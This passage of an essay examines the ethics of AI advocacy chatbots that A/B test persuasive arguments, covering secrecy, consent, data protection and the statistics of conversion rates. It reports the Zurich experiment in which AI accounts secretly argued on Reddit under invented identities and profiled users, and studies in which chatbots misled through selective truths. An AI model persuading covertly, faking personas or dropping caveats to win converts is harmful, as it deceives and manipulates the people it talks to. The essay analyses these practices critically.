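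A group that followed Sidgwick might publicly promise never to suppress counterevidence while privately using B whenever it was confident nobody would find out. Bernard Williams mocked this outlook as "Government House utilitarianism," after the residences of British colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick against Williams. They think consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly or advocate in public.

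Their defense gives advocacy groups only limited freedom. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*, that they accept strong consequentialist reasons to be transparent and avoid secret morality in most circumstances. Hooker (2016) reports in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* that they also concede that people should use rules to make moral decisions. A group that tests arguments every week could hardly claim that each test is a rare exception.

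People can follow a rule for the sake of its results without hiding that reason. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, distinguishes esoteric theories, which imply that some people ought not to believe the true moral theory, from indirect theories, which only recommend that people not reason directly from it. For example, the utilitarian R. M. Hare thought we should usually follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating consequences, but his view doesn't require anyone to be ignorant of the reason. Christiano's policy is similarly indirect, and he explained it in a public blog post. A group could likewise publish its rule against suppressing counterevidence along with its consequentialist reasons for it.

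Cholbi finds many of the usual objections to secret morality weak. Consequentialists can answer complaints about deception or elitism by saying that these are usually wrong but not always. His own objection is that a moral theory has to justify how it distributes benefits and burdens, and that whether a burden on someone is justified depends partly on what that person could accept from their own point of view. He concludes that the whole theory must be open to public scrutiny.

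Cholbi is discussing moral theories, not campaign tactics, but a similar complaint applies to B. Its users become less well informed so that everyone may be safer, and the group never lets them judge whether this is a fair trade. The objection is unlikely to persuade committed consequentialists, who can reply that the users' acceptance of the trade matters only for its effects.

Peter Singer's public advice on giving shows how secrecy can damage trust. In a passage from *One World* (2002), also in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Singer writes that if advocating a very demanding morality leads to worse results, we ought to advocate a less demanding one. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that this is why Singer came to promote giving roughly 10 percent of income when his principles seem to require far more. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Caplan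 later took a podcast interview with Singer as confirmation. Even if Caplan is wrong about Singer's motives, his suspicion is reasonable, because once an advocate has said that he might choose his public message by its effects, people can no longer take the message as evidence of what he believes. A group that openly picks arguments by conversion rate gives people the same reason to doubt everything its chatbot says.

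### Methods that favor the truth

Alexander worries instead that optimizing persuasion doesn't especially help the side that is right. He calls a method of winning disputes an asymmetric weapon if it is stronger in the hands of the good guys, and a symmetric weapon if it works equally well for anyone. His example of an asymmetric weapon is logical debate, because under ideal conditions the side that is right can produce better evidence. He considers violence, documentaries and rhetoric symmetric. For example, Martin Luther King and Hitler both made persuasive emotional appeals.

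Alexander argues that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only "by coincidence," because they happen to have the better speaker or filmmaker. He doesn't tell anyone to give these weapons up, since the other side will use them too, but he doesn't think they are a long-term solution. His position gives some support to the argument from rivals, but it also explains that argument's weakness. If everyone optimizes, the side with the most money or skill will tend to win, and that side may not be right.

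The testing loop is symmetric, since any group can use it to promote anything. Chatbots themselves seem roughly as persuasive arguing for a theory as against it when nobody requires them to be accurate, judging by the average effects that Costello and colleagues found. But in their first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favor.

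The difference was larger when people had to say something publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, and the rise could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about the truth when their reputation is at stake, or they may just find conspiracy theories embarrassing, in which case a more respectable falsehood would spread more easily.

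Requiring accuracy makes a chatbot less symmetric, though not enough to meet Alexander's ideal. Costello and colleagues looked at the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which a chatbot argued for a theory. Belief rose by 5.1 points in these conversations even when the chatbot was told to be truthful, and by about 11 when it wasn't. They call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An accuracy rule wouldn't stop B, because B leaves the experts out instead of misrepresenting them.

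Like Dowding, Alexander wants people who argue to be open to changing their own minds, and a chatbot with a fixed conclusion is not. He compares public argument to a classroom in which everyone believes they are the teacher. When the test scores are terrible, one of them decides that the class needs a more engaging curriculum, which is the same decision a group makes when it A/B tests its arguments.

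He recommends adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate the question together. In his example, two research teams with opposite findings about whether fact-checking backfires designed a larger study together and found that it generally doesn't. An AI safety group could invite a well-informed skeptic to help write the chatbot's account of the main objections, and use only what both approve. This would probably do more than another round of testing to make the chatbot favor the truth.

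Even honest debate may sometimes favor the wrong side, a problem Alexander took up in a later essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). For instance, people could believe a false reassurance that takes a minute to hear over a true warning that takes an hour to explain. A group might see this as a reason to use rhetoric after all, but its opponents can always claim that their own case is too subtle to win fairly.

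### Should the Fund publish its prompts?

This distinction came up when a LessWrong user asked the Fund to release the chatbot's prompts and code. The team refused because people with less integrity could misuse them. Another commenter objected that Alexander was talking about techniques of argument, not tools, and that almost every useful tool could be used for bad ends. The commenter added that the chatbot might argue in ways that favor the truth even if someone could easily adapt its code to do otherwise. The team replied that it was concerned about how easily the code could be adapted.

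This helps reconcile Samin's earlier claims that the method depends on being right and that an altered prompt might argue for anything. Both could be true if the chatbot's instructions contain safeguards that another user could delete. But outsiders can't check this without seeing the instructions, so for now they have to trust the Fund.

The danger of publishing the prompts seems modest. Hackenburg and colleagues published the exact prompts for their persuasive chatbots. They withheld most of the conversation transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their effects on opinion to train a more persuasive model. By that reasoning, the Fund should worry more about its data on which arguments work than about its prompts. Most of the chatbot's 290,000 tokens are about AI safety and would be little help to someone promoting a different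 cause. A company that opposed AI regulation might learn more from them, but it could also learn a good deal by talking to the chatbot.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't see whether the Fund has instructed the chatbot to leave things out. The Fund could publish its rules on accuracy and counterevidence and withhold the rest, or let a few critics read everything and report what they found. Either would address most of the concern about misuse and give users a better reason to believe the chatbot's arguments are honest.

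### Arguing the opposite view

Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether language models would be better at convincing people that AI is *not* a big risk. The Fund could test this by randomly assigning people to its usual chatbot or to a version that argues the opposite. If the two were equally persuasive, the chatbot's success would be almost no evidence that its conclusion is true. In the invented calculation, a group that thought its cause had an 80 percent chance of being right would have no reason to raise that figure just because its chatbot persuaded many people.

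In a fair test, the opposing version should have equally good background material, ideally chosen by people who hold that view, and the same rules on accuracy. Participants should start uncertain, as they did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, because someone who already rates the danger at 90 out of 100 can't move much higher.

The researchers would also have to check that the model argues for its assigned side. In those experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote. A chatbot may argue badly for one side because of how its developer trained it rather than because that side lacks good arguments.

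Novelty could also distort the result. In the first of those experiments, participants said they learned more new information when the chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory, and they rated its arguments as stronger, although fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. An argument that AI will kill everyone may be newer to most people than an argument that it won't. A win for the Fund's side would therefore be some, but not strong, evidence for its conclusion.

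The claim that AIGSI and AISGF make to donors is about what happens when people hear both sides, so a test in which each person hears only one can't confirm it. A closer test would have each participant talk to both versions, in random order.

### Compared with existing advocacy

Most objections to advocacy chatbots compare them with an ideal of honest explanation. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that we should compare them with whatever people would have encountered otherwise. This is like testing a new drug against the existing treatment rather than a placebo. Without the chatbot, an advocacy group might have used an ad, an email or a canvasser, or might not have reached the person at all.

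How powerful chatbots look depends on what they are compared with. According to Tappin, their effect is consistently large compared with no message, smaller compared with written text, and not reliably different from that of a video ad. The comparison also affects how bad they look. Political ads are full of spin and selective evidence, so a chatbot with some of the same faults might still be an improvement. That depends on the model, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

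This is a good argument for letting advocacy groups run chatbots, but a weak one for choosing B over A. If a group has already built both variants, the alternative to B is A, which is more complete, rather than a misleading television ad.

Cheap AI could also make advocacy fairer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive than the canvassers they paid £140 an hour, a rate few small charities could afford. They suggest that widely available persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. The Fund, which pays no salaries, might benefit in this way.

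They also describe how the opposite could happen. The richest campaigns might get the best systems, or power might shift to the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. That would be awkward for an AI safety group whose chatbot ran on a model from a company the group wanted regulated.

Even if everyone had equally good models, small charities would still have trouble getting people to use their chatbots. Tappin notes that far fewer people may be willing to have a long political conversation with a chatbot than to watch a 30-second ad. Large charities can still buy more advertising to bring people to their chatbots, even though small charities may now be able to match them in conversation.

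## Consent, review and data when users are the test subjects

An advocacy group, even a small charity, can use a chatbot to compare two versions of an argument on thousands of visitors, usually without ethics review or the visitors' consent. A psychologist at an American university who wanted to run the same experiment would normally need an ethics board to review the plan first, and participants would usually have to agree to take part.

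### When a message test counts as research

American universities follow the Common Rule, a regulation federal agencies adopted in 1991 and revised heavily in 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." People become human subjects if an investigator gets information about them by interacting with them, or by changing their surroundings for research purposes, and then studies it. Communication counts as interaction, so chatbot users would easily qualify.

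Whether a test is research depends on its purpose. A group that only wants to know which of two greetings keeps visitors on its site is adjusting its own product, but finding out which arguments persuade nurses is a more general aim, especially if the group plans to share the answer. The Fund's stated aim of learning which arguments work for various demographics comes close to the definition of research, which doesn't require random assignment.

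The Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Tests by a group funded by private donations therefore usually fall outside it, even if they otherwise qualify as research. Maryland is an exception. According to the state's Attorney General, a 2002 law applies the federal rules to all research in Maryland, regardless of funding, and allows the Attorney General to sue to stop unlawful studies.

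The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that an ethics board can also waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research isn't practicable without it. A cause chatbot would have trouble meeting the last condition. The Fund's site, for example, already asks for age and profession before the first answer, so it could ask for consent on the same screen.

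### What the Belmont principles would ask

The Common Rule builds on the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979 after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The report (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*) sets out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission declined to make policy for social experiments because it thought their problems might be quite different from those of medicine. Its principles are therefore useful for judging a chatbot, but only by analogy.

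Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. In research, this mainly requires informed consent. Users of an advocacy chatbot would have to know that they are in a test, what it is for, what the group running it records and that they can leave. The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold some details if the study can't work otherwise, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and they plan to explain everything afterward where appropriate. It does not accept inconvenience to the researcher as a reason to withhold them.

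A group could meet these conditions quite easily by telling everyone that it is comparing versions of its chatbot, without saying which sentences differ, and then showing users the difference at the end. The commission also wants researchers to answer direct questions about the research truthfully. The developers would therefore need to state in the chatbot's instructions that it is part of an experiment, so that it can confirm this if a user asks.

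Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the balance of benefits and harms as good as possible. A user of variant B might be needlessly frightened or make a donation they later regret, while the benefit, if any, goes to the whole world. The commission accepts that benefits to others can sometimes justify a risk, but only if researchers have protected the subjects' rights. That condition rules out the argument that high stakes justify almost any treatment of users.

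Justice is about who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission objects to choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate. It would be unjust, for example, to test frightening messages on teenagers because they react strongly. A group would also need a better reason than convenience to try its rough drafts on Reddit users and save the polished version for parliamentary staff.

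### The Zurich experiment

A recent experiment failed on nearly all of these points. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

In an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers reported that they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, a model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 replies,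 and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then published the winner after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours.

The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, shadow bans had hidden the posts of 21 accounts from other users, so the experiment continued with 13. Digital Money Box's *Zurich Uni’s secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors’ opinions* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. The draft's success rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on, because the researchers excluded deleted posts.

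| Source of the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers had profiled people without permission, but the guessed traits added only about one point, which could easily be chance.

The accounts also posted made-up life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, one that wrote "as a Black man" criticizing the Black Lives Matter movement, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they had checked every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI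 Experiment* reprints the instructions in which they told the profiling model that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy because the users had given informed consent, though the users had not.

The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers gave the forum's moderators an approval number. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The moderators wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*,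 the university later said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

The moderators learned of the experiment only when it was over. They said they would have refused permission. They filed a complaint with the university, asking it to apologize and to advise against publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. But it initially considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. After the moderators told the forum's users in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish.

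The researchers had defended the secrecy by arguing that people who have consented to an experiment can't show how anyone behaves when they don't know they are being persuaded. This is a real limitation of paid surveys. It may be a reason not to mark individual comments as AI-generated, but it doesn't explain why an account had to claim to be a rape survivor, or why nobody asked the moderators. One moderator said in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it first.

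The university's judgment that the risks were minimal also seems too narrow. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. An experiment can damage a forum in this way even if no single comment harms its reader.

### What a labeled chatbot avoids

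A cause chatbot that runs on the group's site under its own name avoids the most shocking parts of the Zurich experiment. Nobody mistakes it for a forum member, it doesn't post in a community that has banned it, and it doesn't need an invented biography. The Zurich researchers called their setting ethical because r/changemyview users ask for arguments against their own views. That description fits visitors to a cause chatbot better, since they know whose arguments they are getting.

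Users may still not know that the group is testing anything on them. A model can infer their politics from what they type, as the Zurich model did from old posts, and the group can train a new version on the conversations that changed minds. Staff can also change the plan halfway through without review, and if the group has no ethics committee, nobody will have approved the original plan either. Some of the fabrication problem also remains, because a chatbot can persuade people with survey results it made up.

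Academic studies of persuasion usually deal with the secrecy problem without hiding the whole study. The paid participants in the British experiments knew they were taking part in a study. Swissinfo cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who reviewed the ethics of misinformation research. They accept that researchers sometimes have to disguise the exact purpose, for instance by describing a study of fake news as a study of news in general. But participants should know from the start that they are in a study, consent to the use of their data, and learn the real purpose at the end. This last step, called debriefing, can undo harm as well as inform people, as the corrections did in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

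Some academic studies go through ethics review but don't ask participants for consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19* reports A/B tests of vaccination ads in six countries, run through Meta's advertising system. The review board at the University of Texas at Austin approved the study without requiring consent because the researchers saw only totals, not individuals' data. An advocacy group could test its ads in the same way, but it couldn't use that justification for a chatbot whose transcripts its staff read.

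### Facebook, OkCupid and the case for testing

People had much the same argument in 2014, when Facebook published an experiment on the moods of its users. In January 2012 it had let researchers alter the news feeds of about 689,000 people, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. According to *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread through social networks. Soon afterward, the dating site OkCupid admitted that it had told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm had predicted the opposite.

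The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that both companies had broken Maryland's law on human research. In *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering*, Grimmelmann (2014) wanted companies to get consent and outside review for their experiments, not to stop experimenting. Both companies denied wrongdoing (UM Carey Law, *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*).

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and Christopher Chabris, a psychologist, took the companies' side in a 2015 op-ed. In the excerpt posted by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), they call the outrage misguided and blame "a kind of moral illusion." Meyer and other colleagues later studied this illusion. As *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes it, people object to a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for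 everyone. For instance, someone might accept a hospital printing a safety checklist on staff badges, or on a poster, but object to the hospital assigning patients at random to find out which works better.

Psychologists disagree about how general this reaction is. Nina Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that the aversion to experiments was neither generalizable nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) point out that the exact repetition reproduced the effect and that the variations changed the scenarios in several ways. How common the aversion is doesn't settle whether it is mistaken.

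The defense works well for harmless tests. If a group could properly explain unintended goals with either a chess example or a thermostat example, it isn't wronging anyone by trying both, because without the test it would guess which one to use and give it to everybody.

Meyer's argument works less well for A and B because it depends on both options being unobjectionable, which is more than being lawful. OkCupid's false compatibility scores would have been wrong even without an experiment, and so would leaving out a caveat to win converts. Random assignment doesn't make B acceptable, although it doesn't make B worse and spares half the users from seeing it.

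Testing can also create obligations that the message alone doesn't. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst says that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them of the risks even when those are low. Chatbot users provide such a service when their reactions help a group persuade later visitors. They may be glad to do it, but the group can't know that without asking them.

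On his blog, The Laboratorium (2015), Grimmelmann adds that many of Facebook's critics objected mainly to the manipulation itself, as an affront to dignity and autonomy, rather than to any extra risk. People in the industry found this bizarre, since Facebook was already adjusting everyone's feed for hundreds of other reasons. They were right to ask for consistency, but a critic can reply that some of those other adjustments may be wrong too.

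### Opinions, ages and professions

Users who agree to talk with a chatbot haven't agreed to every later use of the transcript. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing personal data that reveal someone's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless one of several exceptions applies. A user who tells a chatbot that governments should ban superintelligent AI has probably revealed a political opinion. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection also covers information that reveals these opinions or beliefs indirectly, so an advocacy group can't avoid the rule by having a model infer a user's politics.

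The most obvious exception is explicit consent for a stated purpose. Another allows nonprofits with political or philosophical aims to process data about their members and people in regular contact with them, but this is unlikely to cover a stranger who visits the site once. An American group isn't automatically exempt, because the GDPR also applies to organizations outside the EU that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, but a transcript without a name may still identify someone who has described their job, town and family.

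Experiments can also reveal things that ordinary records don't. Felten (2015), in *Privacy and A/B Experiments*, argues that an experiment can affect privacy even if the company collects the same data as before. Suppose a group's chatbot mentions children to some parents and records who then signs. The group still collects only signatures, but it learns something about how to persuade these parents that they never chose to tell it.

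Under the GDPR, organizations may collect only the data they need for their purpose. The Fund has a weak case so far for asking about age and profession, since personal details made little difference to persuasion in the British experiments or in Zurich. Knowing a user's profession might help the chatbot choose an illustration, but the question could be optional, and the site could discard the answer when the conversation ends. A group that wants to learn what works for each profession would need far more users than the invented trial had, and until it had them, it couldn't use the personal details it collected.

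A better reason to ask about age is to keep children out of experiments. That requires knowing only whether the user is an adult.

### Workable safeguards

A group without paid staff can't copy a university's ethics office, but most of the useful protections are cheap.

The notice can be three sentences long and appear before the first answer: "We are comparing versions of this chatbot to see which changes more minds. If you agree, we will keep your conversation for 90 days and study it. You can say no and still use the chatbot." This doesn't reveal what the versions are, so it shouldn't spoil the comparison. At the end, users should be able to see how the versions differed. Someone who talked to version B would then see the sentence about expert disagreement that it left out, and have a chance to withdraw their signature.

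Refusing has to be as easy as agreeing, and people who refuse should get a standard version outside the test. If users decide before the software assigns them a variant, the comparison stays fair among those who agree, though the result may not hold for those who refuse. Users should also be able to leave later and have their transcript deleted, but the advocacy group would still need to report how many left each variant. For a harmless test that records only anonymous totals, a notice and a way to opt out may be enough. If the group stores opinions or tests emotional appeals, it should get explicit consent first.

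Outside review matters most for tests that the staff are tempted to approve. The Common Rule requires a board of at least five people, including someone from outside the institution, and bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A small group could manage with three reviewers, including one skeptic about its cause. They could approve routine wording changes as a class and individually review appeals to fear, requests for money and anything that removes a caveat. Zurich's committee gave sensible advice that the researchers were free to ignore, so these reviewers need a veto. Any change of plan also has to go back to them.

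Reviewers of a cause chatbot also have to ask whether they would be happy for everyone to see the winning version. Under the Common Rule, American ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying what a study finds, such as its effects on public policy. For a medical study, this keeps the board out of politics. But if B wins, the trial's 1,000 users will be a small part of its audience, and most of the harm or good will come after the trial.

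Minors should be able to ask the chatbot questions without becoming test subjects. The Common Rule's exemption for brief, harmless experiments covers only adults, and a chatbot that argues that everyone may die might not be harmless to a 13-year-old. The group could give minors a plain explanation, keep no transcripts of their chats and never ask them for money.

Some adults will need protection too. A user may write that they can't sleep because of AI or no longer see the point of planning a future. The chatbot should then stop trying to persuade them, point them to help and drop the conversation from the test. The group can't rely on the conversion rate to detect distress, because a terrified person may be more likely to sign. It should count signs of distress for each variant and stop any variant that produces noticeably more of them, even if that variant has the highest conversion rate.

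Finally, the group should publish its results, including the wording of every variant, the numbers and the tests that found no effect. Users would then get something back for their help, and critics could check whether caveats keep disappearing. Publication also helps catch mistakes. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers behind a prominent persuasion study learned of problems with their public dataset, told the journal and supplied the raw data. They say a reanalysis supports the original findings. An advocacy group should publish totals rather than transcripts, to protect its users' privacy and prevent misuse.

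## What conversion scores measure, and how to measure understanding

A group that publishes its test results has to state clearly what they measure. Campaigns count ratings, survey answers, clicks and signatures, but a person can provide any of these without understanding the argument.

### The Fund's ratings

After a reply, the AI Safety and Governance Fund's chatbot asks "How helpful was this?" Users answer on a scale from 0, labeled "Not at all," to 10, labeled "Completely changed my mind." When Samin announced the chatbot, it had 24 ratings, averaging 4.46 with a median of 5. The Fund gives the same figures on its home page and concludes that users on average "moved nearly halfway toward having their minds completely changed."

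The ratings don't support that conclusion, because one end of the scale is about helpfulness and the other is about changing one's mind. A 5 could come from someone who became fairly worried about AI, or from someone who found the answer clear and still disagrees. People who already agreed have no obvious answer to give. One of them gave a 0 and explained that they had been convinced beforehand. Some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, which Samin finds suspicious, since they presumably hadn't changed their minds. There are so few ratings that removing that one 0 would raise the average to 4.65.

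Samin worries most about who chooses to rate. If ten people left without rating the chatbot for every one who rated it, the average for everyone could be anywhere from 1.3, if those who left would have given it a 1 on average, to 5.9, if they would have given it a 6. The average also depends on where users come from. Samin reported that it was noticeably higher among people who came through ads, and that the overall average fell after he posted about the chatbot on the Effective Altruism Forum. AIGSI and AISGF have since listed the ratings from ads separately and called them more representative. They probably represent the public better than forum readers' ratings, but they still come only from people who clicked on an ad, used the chatbot and chose to rate a reply.

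The Fund also asks its question only once, so it doesn't know what users believed before the chat, and it has no control group. It could instead ask users before and after the chat how likely they think the danger is, and ask about helpfulness separately. Samin has said the team will try some better questions that LessWrong users suggested.

A comparison group makes a conversion rate much easier to interpret. In experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues counted how many participants who had opposed a position ended up supporting it. The rate was 48 percent after a conversation with AI and 24 to 34 percent after one with a human, depending on the kind of persuader. Some of those 48 percent may have been wavering or answering carelessly. But that should be about equally common in the other groups, so it mostly cancels out of the AI's lead of 16.5 points (95 percent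 confidence interval 12.9 to 20.1).

### Listing the causes of extinction

A LessWrong commenter suggested that the Fund borrow a measure from the commenter's own group's research, and the team called it a great idea. People list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, in order of probability. They then read an article or watch a video, and make the list again. Anyone who adds AI or moves it up counts as converted. The commenter said conversion rates were typically 30 to 65 percent.

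The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one of the studies, in which Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. The share who converted ranged from 26 to 64 percent across the groups and averaged 40 percent. She didn't test how long the effect lasted.

The question doesn't mention AI, so people who name AI before seeing the article have thought of it themselves. This makes the question useful for tracking public awareness. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto reports that the share of Americans who named AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in the latest of four surveys. Otto calls the measure rough because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously.

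The question works less well right after a video about AI and extinction, when participants have AI on their minds and can guess what the researchers hope to hear. A ranking also doesn't show how likely people think any of the events are. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity will still rank it first if everything else seems less likely.

Another problem is that the scoring rule counts movement in only one direction. Suppose that 15 percent of people would move AI up on a second try and 15 percent would move it down, for no particular reason. The study would report a conversion rate of 15 percent even though overall opinion hadn't shifted. A control group that read about something else would reveal this.

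*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people who attended a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on why advanced AI threatens extinction. After the talk, Greg Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, 33 percent raised their estimate of the risk and 7 percent lowered it. The average estimate rose from about 50 to 57 percent, while the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. A fundraiser could therefore truthfully report either the 20-point shift in the median or the smaller rise in the average. The study had no control group, so neither figure separates the effect of the arguments from social pressure at the event, which Kestin and Soares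 acknowledge as a possible influence.

The choice of measure can also change which message looks best. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, seven groups of 50 Americans each saw a different news item. An item from The Economist converted 52 percent on the list question, and a Fox News video converted about 30 percent, but both raised people's average estimate of the chance of extinction by about 8 percentage points. With 50 people per group, each conversion rate also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

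### Clicks and shares

AIGSI and AISGF report a 5 percent click rate and a 5 to 6 percent share rate for their ads. The Fund calculates the share rate among people who clicked, so if 10,000 people see an ad, about 500 click on it and 25 to 30 share it.

People may click because they are worried, curious or eager to argue, and they may share an ad to warn their friends or to make fun of it. AIGSI and AISGF judge from the comments that they are convincing people, but commenters are another self-selected group. The Fund's team has said it doesn't know how much people change their minds in the long run and would need a bigger budget to find out.

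The team had the very good idea of running nonsensical ads on Twitter to check how meaningful the numbers there were. It found that the results were mostly noise, which is one reason it preferred Reddit. A nonsense ad works as a control because it shows how many people will click on anything.

### The arithmetic of B's lead

In the invented test, 28 percent of A's users converted and 34 percent of B's. Some of them might have signed without any chatbot. If 20 percent of people would convert after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, A's effect is 8 points and B's is 14. The gap between A and B is still 6 points, because the same 20 points are subtracted from both rates.

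The 95 percent interval around that gap comes from a standard formula, in which *p* is a conversion rate, *n* is the number of users, and *SE* is the standard error, or how much the measured gap would typically vary from one test to the next:

SE = √[*p*A(1 − *p*A)/*n*A + *p*B(1 − *p*B)/*n*B]

SE = √[(0.28 × 0.72)/1,000 + (0.34 × 0.66)/1,000] ≈ 0.0206

0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.02 to 0.10

Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95 percent of tests. The group would need four times as many users to halve the interval's width.

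Testing more users wouldn't separate the effects of B's two changes, though. The table gives two sets of conversion rates, either of which would have produced the same result.

| Version | Omission does most of the work | Appeal does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| A: caveat, no appeal to children | 28% | 28% |
| No caveat, no appeal | 33% | 28% |
| Caveat and appeal | 29% | 34% |
| B: no caveat, appeal | 34% | 34% |

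In the first case, the group gets five of its six points by not mentioning that experts disagree. In the second, it could restore the sentence without losing any points. The four-variant test could distinguish these cases with the same 2,000 users, 500 for each version. Comparing the 1,000 users who saw the caveat with the 1,000 who didn't would measure the effect of the omission, still with a margin of error of about 4 points. The test would be less precise about whether the two changes reinforce each other, with a margin of about 8 points.

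B's lead also means less if the group tried many variants. If 20 variants all have a true conversion rate of 28 percent and each gets 1,000 users, the best will score about 30.7 percent on average by luck alone. If a group runs 20 separate tests between equally good variants and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, it has a 64 percent chance of declaring at least one false winner (1 − 0.95²⁰). A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25 percent for 20 tests. Chance would produce a gap like B's about 0.4 percent of the time, so the gap is convincing for a single planned test but not as the best result out of 20.

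Even when the winning argument is better, its score will tend to be too high, because the group picked it partly for lucky results. The group can correct this by testing the argument again on new users and reporting only the second result.

A pilot study on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how tempting it is to name a most persuasive message even when the results don't identify one. Noah Wilson had 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk and say whether it had made them more concerned. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Wilson reported this clearly and called for larger studies, but still suggested that a story about gradual loss of control might be especially effective.

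### Quizzes and explanations

A measure of understanding should show whether people understood the group's reasons, which is also what matters on Klenk's account of manipulation. The most obvious candidate is a factual quiz.

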